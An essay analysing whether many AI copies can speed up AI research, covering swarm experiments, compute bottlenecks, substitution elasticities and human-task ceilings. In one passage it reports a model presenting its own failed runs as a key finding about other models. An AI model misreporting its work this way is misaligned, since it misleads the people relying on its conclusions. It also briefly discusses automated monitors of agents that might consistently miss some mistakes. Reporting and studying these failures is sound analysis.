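In the SwarmWorld experiment, Pal, Wang and Buehler let agents build up technology in a simulated world, either in contact with one another or alone. They concluded that contact helped most when the agents had to build and maintain many connected technologies, and not when the aim was "only to find one record-setting object" (quoted in Downes 2026, *SwarmWorld*). Some agents became explorers and others became builders or maintainers, though nobody had assigned them roles. They settled into small neighbourhoods linked by a few go-betweens, which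 is one way to avoid everyone having to read everything.

AI research involves both kinds of work. A company's training software is large and has many connected parts that agents could improve together, while developing a new kind of model is closer to making a single record-setting find. Copies may therefore speed up routine work much more than they increase the number of breakthroughs.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

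The most impressive result from a swarm so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

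OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided research among thousands of agents. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It gave different groups different versions of each question. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. It encouraged the groups to try varied approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the rest. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and had a proof 88 hours after the start.

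The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 of them had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. One agent writing at that speed would need a century to produce as much text. Much of the agents' text was presumably duplication and dead ends. If Ord's values of λ hold for a group this large, which is a big assumption, a single agent would have needed one to six years to do as well.

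The cost was modest for a result of this importance. OpenAI's executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

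It is harder to say how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI used a new model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a better version partway through. It has not reported what 100 agents would have done with the same model and hints, or what 10,000 agents would have done with an older model. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, similarly wonders how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

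People also supplied some of the coordination by deciding which problem looked most promising, moving the agents to it and arranging for the groups to share their insights. The central method doesn't seem to have required thousands of agents. Scientific American reports that the proof followed a method similar to one two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using on the same problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public, though it can't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

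Most likely, the better model made the proof possible and the large group made it fast. The group could try many approaches at once and work on both possible answers to the question, so it didn't lose months on the wrong one. That fits Naam's view that agents add speed, but it also shows how much speed can matter, since people might never start a search that would take a single agent years.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to swarms of agents. The agents needed little besides their own reasoning, some code and a stored copy of the internet. GPT-6 Astra then took only 17 more hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. Ten thousand agents trying to improve a language model would have to test their ideas in trial training runs, which would need many more chips.

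## Does computing power become the limit instead of researchers?

Researchers have to test a proposed change to a training method to find out whether it will make a better language model. They typically train two small models that differ only in that change, compare how well each predicts text it hasn't seen, repeat the comparison to rule out luck, and then move on to larger models. Many ideas fail at that last stage. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Anson Ho, who quotes Paino in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), adds that other ideas are of little use until models are large. For example, teaching a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it matters a great deal at the scale of GPT-5.

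Every experiment uses computing power, and copying an AI system doesn't increase the supply. A company with many copies may therefore have far more ideas than it can test.

### Copies and experiments share the chips

Even a small trial takes far more computation than running a copy for a day. At six operations per parameter for each token, training a model with a billion parameters, tiny by the standards of 2026, on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A copy in the earlier example, which uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, would take about ten weeks to use as many. If a million of that company's 5 million copies each ran such a trial every day, the trials would need 14 times the computing power that the company gets from all the chips it uses to run models. That multiple would be a few times smaller if the chips work more efficiently in training.

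In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant use of four machines full of H100 chips. If the agents' thinking had cost nothing, most runs would have been only 10 to 30 percent cheaper.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 500 American AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power. But at the time, a laboratory could get more talent only by hiring people. A laboratory that can copy AI systems to do its research has much less reason to worry about talent and much more use for chips.

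### A formula for replacing experiments with thought

Copies could make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Tom Davidson works through the consequences in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics. Applied to AI research, it is

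R = [α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- R is research output.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, from people and copies together.
- α is the weight on experiment compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (here not a correlation) determines the elasticity of substitution: σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1, and enough of one input can always make up for a lack of the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α L^(1−α), and extra labour can raise output without limit, though each addition raises it by less. If ρ is below 0, the scarcer input limits output.

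Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights, experiment compute stays fixed, and ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If labour rises tenfold, L^ρ is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and 0.815^(−5) is 2.8, so ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the research output. Davidson treats this output as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting the duplication penalty, λ, to 1.

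As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, leaving R = α^(1/ρ) K. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, α^(1/ρ) is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so AI copies could make progress at most 32 times as fast, however many there were and however clever. With ρ = −1, they could at most double its speed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
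| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

A tenfold increase in labour has a similar effect in most rows, so the first wave of copies would make research two or three times as fast almost regardless of ρ. The disagreement is about the effect of later copies.

Davidson considers α less important than ρ, but α can change the ceiling considerably. Raising the weight on experiment compute from one half to two thirds would lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

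The ceiling also rises with the number of chips, because doubling K doubles it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a company's experiment compute quadrupled in a year, a ceiling of 32 would become 128. The limit is therefore strictest in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed.

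Since copies and experiments use the same chips, the company also has to decide how to divide them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that an AI developer chooses the split that produces the most research. The paper models only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves other uses of computing power to later work, but the same rule can be applied to the split between copies and experiments. Suppose ρ = −0.2, the weights are equal, and the best split today is half for copies and half for experiments. If better software lets each copy run on a thousandth of the computing power while experiments need as much as before, the best share for copies falls to 24 percent. If each copy needs only a millionth, the share falls to 9 percent. These results make AI 2027's forecast that a leading company will use only 6 percent of its computing power to run its AI researchers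 less surprising.

### Looking for σ in company spending

When Davidson wrote, nobody had estimated σ for AI research, so the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Davidson quotes a passage in which Epoch AI cited a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed-up of less than sixfold. Davidson puts the economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and about 100 times.

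Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. Their method relies on prices. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy more computing power per employee, and how much more depends on how well one can replace the other. If chips become ten times cheaper and σ is 2, computing power per employee should rise a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, it should only about triple. In logarithms,

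ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of σ.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research in this period, so L is the number of employees.

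They estimated σ in two ways. When K is the amount of computing power used for research, σ is 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing power and there is no ceiling. When K is instead the number of "near-frontier" experiments a company can run, meaning trials sized in proportion to its largest training runs, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

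The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, computing power became far cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much computing power that its share of their research spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive despite cheaper chips because they are sized in proportion to training runs, which grew very fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

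Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if computing power alone were the correct input. However, the data are worse for the version with near-frontier experiments. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it the same for every company and year, and it is hard to learn from such data how companies respond when the number changes. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the equation fits 98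 percent of the variation.

Whitfill and Wu report that their other checks gave similar answers, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first version's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap the speed-up at roughly 300 times, although the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1, where there is no cap. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49 for the first version and −0.77 for the second, which is even further below zero, the lowest possible value of σ.

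More careful statistics could not settle much with this data, because the headcounts include cooks and salespeople as well as researchers, many of the wages come from job advertisements, and all employees count as equally able. The estimates are still useful because they show that the argument depends on the size of the experiments AI systems need to learn from. Computing power is a weak limit if small experiments are enough, but a strong one if the experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

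### Can copies do more with fewer chips?

Davidson expects computing power to limit progress less than the economic estimates imply, and most of his reasons concern how much computing an experiment needs.

Better software lets a laboratory run more experiments, as well as more copies of its AI systems, on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of that level. Labour and experiments then both grow during a software intelligence explosion, even though the number of chips does not. But Epoch AI had already warned in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that software progress elsewhere might not greatly reduce the computing power that experiments need.

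The usual reply to Davidson is that experiments have to grow in scale with the best models. More efficient software lets a laboratory train a better model on the same chips, but a trial that uses 1 percent of that model's training compute still takes as many chips as before. Davidson answers that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anybody could run fell considerably. If software progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed down, but it didn't.

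Ho's newer argument weakens that answer, because the growth of training runs may itself have produced much of the progress. Some improvements save more computing power in larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the modern type of model, and LSTMs, an older type. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend is extended to 10²³ operations, about the size of a large training run, the total gain in efficiency is more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. On this account, software seemed to improve year after year partly because companies used a few old ideas at ever larger scales, which copies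 of AI systems couldn't do with a fixed number of chips.

The evidence for this account is also limited. Gundlach's largest experiments used 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the figure of 20,000 extrapolates far beyond what the study tested. Ho also thinks that better training data explain a large part of recent progress, because models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Copies might need relatively few large experiments to improve data or build practice environments for models.

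This illustrates Davidson's point that there are several routes to better AI. In the formula, the scarcer input limits progress, but a laboratory can choose research that suits its resources, and copies need only one route that works. For instance, improving the tools and instructions around a finished model takes little computing power. Ho answers that large gains of this kind are probably hard to find, or somebody would have found them already, but he concedes that a great many brilliant AI researchers might find what human researchers have missed.

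The copies could also run better experiments. They could remove mistakes from the code, stop unpromising trials early and work out the smallest model needed to answer a research question. Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research, because a washing machine factory has no equivalent to a smaller experiment. Those estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not of having smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

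Even within manufacturing, the estimates typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by only about a factor of two. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises output by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4 and by 41 percent if ρ is 0. Ordinary errors in the data could easily hide this gap of three percentage points. Yet with unlimited labour, the speed-up stays below sixfold if ρ is −0.4 and has no limit if ρ is 0. This seems to me a better reason to distrust the borrowed estimates than any particular difference between factories and laboratories.

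Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. Davidson borrows an explanation from the growth economist Charles Jones, who suggests that producers struggle to use a sudden influx of workers at first but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. People might take decades to do this, while Davidson thinks fast copies could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That is probably too optimistic, because the copies would have to test new ways of doing research as well as think of them.

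Davidson also infers ρ from how large the maximum speed-up could plausibly be. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with almost unlimited thinking, he finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. These judgements rule out most of the economic estimates and leave a ρ between −0.2 and 0 as most likely. They are informed guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a lower maximum.

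The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Effective training compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ho expects computing power to be a strong limit, but still gives about a 15 percent chance of software progress of that size in a year.

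### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so research labour rose 900-fold. The copies came with their own computing power, and the supply for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how much faster the researchers thought a past project of theirs would have gone, and how much faster the whole field would move. Converted into speed-ups, their answers were:

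| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years of normal progress, 2–2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 20 times over 60 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years, 2.5–3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times over 3 years, 5–10 over 10 |

Most of them said the main obstacle was the time and computing power that experiments take. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously. They disagreed most about how much the copies could save. Researcher 5 thought that better allocation of staff and chips would speed up a project by 5 percent, while Researcher 3 thought it would speed one up by 10 to 100 times. Guesses about the speedup from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5 percent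 to tenfold.

They also disagreed about whether the advantage would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster. That decline would make sense if the copies quickly used up the improvements that need few chips. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour doubles the pace if ρ is −1 and raises it 20-fold if ρ is about −0.07, so the researchers' answers cover nearly the whole disputed range of ρ. Davidson's preferred values, from −0.2 to 0, imply a 10- to 30-fold speed-up, and most of the answers are lower. Scarce chips may not be why they are lower. One interviewee worried that extra researchers would mainly create work for each other, an effect that λ represents. If λ is 0.7, the speed-up is only about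 11-fold even at ρ = 0.

The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, and they were guessing before reasoning models or capable research agents existed. The scenario also gives the copies their own computing power, which a real company would have to take from other uses, such as experiments.

### Measuring it directly

The question was still open in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data, and the computing power for training and running models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Whitfill and Ho called for experiments in November 2025 because the debate relied on such shaky data and assumptions. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ.

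It may be easier to learn about ρ, which measures how readily thinking can replace experiments, by reducing experiment compute than by adding enormous numbers of copies. An experimenter could randomly assign different amounts of computing power to similar teams, or to copies of the same agent, and compare what they discover. If thinking and experiment compute have equal weights, a team with a tenth of its usual experiment compute needs ten times as much thinking to keep up its pace when ρ is 0, and about 81 times as much when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is −0.4, no amount of thinking is enough. Even a fairly rough trial could distinguish these outcomes.

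*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that could support part of this. It gives an AI research agent a fixed budget and deducts from that budget when the agent generates data, trains models or evaluates them. When the budget runs out, any training in progress stops. The agent can see how much is left and has to decide how to spend it, and an experimenter can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. To estimate σ, the experimenter would also have to vary how much the agent can think.

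Some experiments already offer evidence on whether thinking can replace trials. *PrimeScientist* (2026) tested an automated research system that used 38 percent of its tokens on planning. On six tasks, it did as well as or better than a system called AutoResearch, with 112 research attempts instead of 158. Planning therefore replaced 29 percent of the attempts, far less than the tenfold cut that would separate the theories.

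In a larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared how well 18 models used the same resources. The models worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Each of the 153 attempts had eight powerful chips and no internet access, and some lasted more than a week. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.5 only 8 percent.

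When Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs at an equal number of experiments, the ranking barely changed. Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad result, or treated a crash caused by their own code as evidence against it. The stronger ones repeated borderline trials and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Some models built small simulations to investigate a problem before using the chips for another training run.

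This supports Davidson's claim that smarter researchers get more out of the same experiments. It is weaker evidence about copying, because a thousand copies of GPT-5.5 might all give up on the same good idea after one bad result. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

The model in that contest has 124 million parameters. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many, and Prime Intellect is unsure whether the improvements would work in larger models. METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on training to see how well a new method works in a leading model. A randomised trial would need many such training runs. Only a few companies could pay for that, so their staff are best placed to find out whether small experiments can replace large ones.

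## Where do human researchers still set the pace?

A laboratory with plenty of chips and model copies still has to wait for its staff whenever a project reaches a step that AI can't do. Starting more copies doesn't help, because they all lack the same abilities. Copying therefore removes the limit set by the number of human researchers only on tasks that the model can do.

### The ceiling

Suppose a research project takes 1,000 hours of work, and only people can do 100 of them. If copies did the rest instantly, the project would still take 100 hours, so unlimited copies make it at most ten times as fast. If only 10 hours need a person, the limit is a hundred times as fast. In general, if a share *h* of the work needs people, the maximum speedup is 1/*h*. This is Amdahl's law again, with *h* in place of the share of the work that has to happen in sequence.

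Real copies take some time to do their part, so the project's speedup falls short of the ceiling. If *h* is a tenth, copies that are 20 times faster than people make the project about 7 times as fast, and copies that are 100 times faster make it about 9 times as fast. Making the copies another thousand times faster would add less than one to the project's speedup.

A task may still need a person because the model can't do it, because nobody can tell whether the model has done it properly, or because company rules require a person to approve it.

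The company can hire more people for the remaining work, but then the number of people limits research output again. If a share *h* of all research needs people, *L* researchers can support research output of at most *L*/*h*. Automation that stops at nine tenths multiplies research output by ten once. After that, output again grows only as fast as the number of researchers. In the growth equation, a one-off increase in research output speeds up technological growth only temporarily.

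### Benjamin Jones's model

The simple ceiling assumes that a laboratory needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, so that doing more of one kind can't make up for a lack of another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, relaxes this assumption. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose growth models appeared earlier.) In his model, research consists of many tasks, and the pace of progress is proportional to

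[average of *r*^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

where *r* is the amount a laboratory gets done on each task. The exponent θ (theta) is negative and sets the strength of the bottlenecks, much as ρ did in the formula for thinking and experiments. The further it is below zero, the more the slowest tasks hold back the whole. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, which is how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts.

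The laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it buys the most progress. If people do ten equal tasks and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost, the work becomes ten times as fast at θ = −1. The laboratory can then move all its staff to the tenth task, which gives that task ten times as many people and makes it ten times as fast again. The total speedup is a hundredfold, above the simple ceiling of tenfold.

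Real laboratories already use machines. In rich countries about two thirds of research spending goes on people, so Jones starts from there. If AI becomes infinitely productive at everything machines do, the most that progress can speed up is:

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Fixed proportions (θ → −∞) | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25 percent | 2 | 4 | 8 |
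| 50 percent | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

Even the top row is optimistic, since it also assumes perfect microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI performs only half of what machines do in research, the 2.25 falls to 1.44.

Jones applies the model to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At θ = −1, no number of geniuses can make progress ten times as fast unless AI can do about half of the tasks that people do now. Past that point, the range of tasks AI can do still matters more than how productive it is at each one. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to become about 100 times as productive if AI does 60 percent of those tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it does 80 percent. A company that wants faster research should therefore prefer a new model that can do more kinds of work over more copies of the old one.

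The best evidence on θ comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. Jones also points out that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists have not come to understand the economy a million times faster.

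That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so θ could be different for AI. The larger numbers in the table are also probably too high, because they are calculated as if ten times as many people finish a task ten times as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Jones also holds wages constant. If every laboratory suddenly wanted the few people who can do the remaining tasks, their pay would rise and each budget would buy less of their time.

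### Which parts of AI research can AI do?

Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is similar, except that it also needs experiments.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with people from AI companies, universities and government. It arranges the tasks of AI research as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them, and setting the direction of a whole research programme at the top.

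In mid-2025 AI was most useful on the bottom rung. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

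AI systems quickly got better at reproducing research results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this skill on which they went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to scores near the maximum fifteen months later.

A benchmark covers only the tasks that somebody found easy to test. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore listed more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company, and proposed rating each from 0 to 5:

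- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives.
- 3: AI does large parts under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result.
- 5: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

In September, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic applied this scale to their own company in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task,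 and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. It reached at least level 3 in more than 90 percent of all Anthropic's AI research and development, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

Staff save time even on tasks that Claude doesn't lead, and they still spend some on those it does, so people do part of nearly every task. It would therefore be wrong to use 74 percent as the human share in the ceiling formula, which would give a maximum speed-up of only 1.35. If supervising takes one hour for every ten that a task used to take, the ceiling is tenfold, just as it would be if people did a tenth of the tasks entirely by themselves. The ratings don't measure how much of each task is left to people. They also come from Anthropic's own model, although the company plans to let outside evaluators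 check them.

### Trying to replace a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including analyzing data, planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues, so a score of 100 percent would mean a manager could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

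A model that scores 65 percent doesn't save 65 percent of the work, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every result, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions.

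In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These weaknesses are on the upper rungs of the CSET ladder.

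The tests slightly understate what models can do, because Epoch AI drops a task once models can do it. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks are therefore the ones AI can't yet do. But Epoch AI's staff still have to do that work, and they would have to even with a million copies of Fable 5.2.

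### Checking becomes the slow step

When copies of an AI system produce code or hypotheses, people have more of both to check. Suppose a programmer spends six hours a day writing code and two hours reviewing it. If copies write the code instantly, the programmer can review for all eight hours, and output quadruples. It can't rise further until someone finds a faster way to review.

Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

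Other sciences seem to be heading the same way. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so even a scientist who spent all the saved time on more research would get only about a fifth more done. About 41 percent of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent had a shrinking one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. That conclusion is reasonable, but the answers are the scientists' own impressions, and Google, which sells AI systems, took part in the study. A backlog could also grow because AI suggests many hypotheses that aren't worth testing.

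Copies could do the checking too. Anthropic already relies on automated monitors to supervise its agents. IT之家 reports that the monitors flag about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week for closer review, and that people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. This keeps the human share of the checking tiny, but if the monitors consistently miss some kind of mistake, people may never see an example of it.

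Copies may not be good enough checkers for research. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In the team experiments described earlier, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof without anyone's judgement. AI research only partly avoids it. A training run shows whether a new method predicts text better, but somebody still has to notice if an experiment gave the models it tested too few tokens.

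### Does a country still need many researchers?

In the growth models, a large population is an advantage because it contains more potential researchers. If chips can supply research labour, a small country with many data centres might do more research than a large one with many universities.

Which country can do more research depends on *h*, the share of research that needs people. Suppose that share is a tenth, and people can also do the rest of the work. Country A has 1,000 researchers and unlimited chips. Country B has 10,000 researchers but only enough chips to run copies that do the work of 9,000 more. Country A can do as much research as 10,000 people without AI, because its 1,000 researchers can't direct or check more than that. Country B can do as much as 19,000. If the human share falls to a hundredth, country A's output rises to that of 100,000 people, while country B stays at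 19,000 for lack of chips. Country A overtakes country B when the human share falls below about 5 percent.

The case for computing power as the limit on progress is strongest in AI research itself. The leading AI companies have an estimated 10,000 employees, fewer than one for every 100,000 people in India, so any large country has enough people for a workforce of that size. But most countries lack the chips, since less than a fifth of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone outside the United States and China.

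Access to models has not followed population so far either. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with its share of the working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Canada 2.9 times, but India only 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Use rose strongly with income. The figures cover one company's chatbot and all kinds of work, so they are weak evidence about laboratories in particular, but nothing in them suggests that AI is helping populous, poorer countries catch up in research.

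China offers the best argument that trained people still matter. With about a seventh as much computing power as the United States, Chinese companies have produced open-weight models that are about three months behind the best closed models on Raschka's index. If progress depended only on chips, the gap should be wider. However, a follower needs fewer chips than a leader, and distillation may also have helped. The Chinese record shows that skilled people can stay close behind with limited chips, but it is weaker evidence that they could take the lead that way.

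Skilled people matter more outside AI research. Developing a new drug takes technicians, doctors and patients willing to join a trial, and a country can't supply them by building data centres. In Jones's terms, experiments make up a large share of the tasks in such fields, so progress may speed up only modestly even if the AI is superhuman. A country with many hospitals and trained laboratory staff keeps its advantage there and gains more from a good model than a country without them.

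A large pool of graduates is therefore likely to become less valuable for work that copies can do, while people who can choose a research direction or spot a bad experiment become more valuable. Today's graduates may later become those people, but researchers usually develop judgement through years of simpler work, which companies may stop hiring people to do. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether AI companies lay off junior engineers while hiring more research scientists. A country whose companies did this might save money for a decade and then have too few senior researchers, which would matter only if AI progress still depended on them.

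### How fast is the human share shrinking?

The main objection to the arguments above is that models keep improving, so a tenfold ceiling on the pace of research this year may be a hundredfold ceiling a few years later. While copies are plentiful, research output is *L*/*h*, so it doubles each time *h* halves, even if the number of researchers stays the same. The first halvings look unimpressive because automating half of the work at most doubles the pace, whereas going from 98 to 99 percent raises the ceiling from 50 times to 100 times. People who see the same slow start can therefore reasonably expect very different outcomes.

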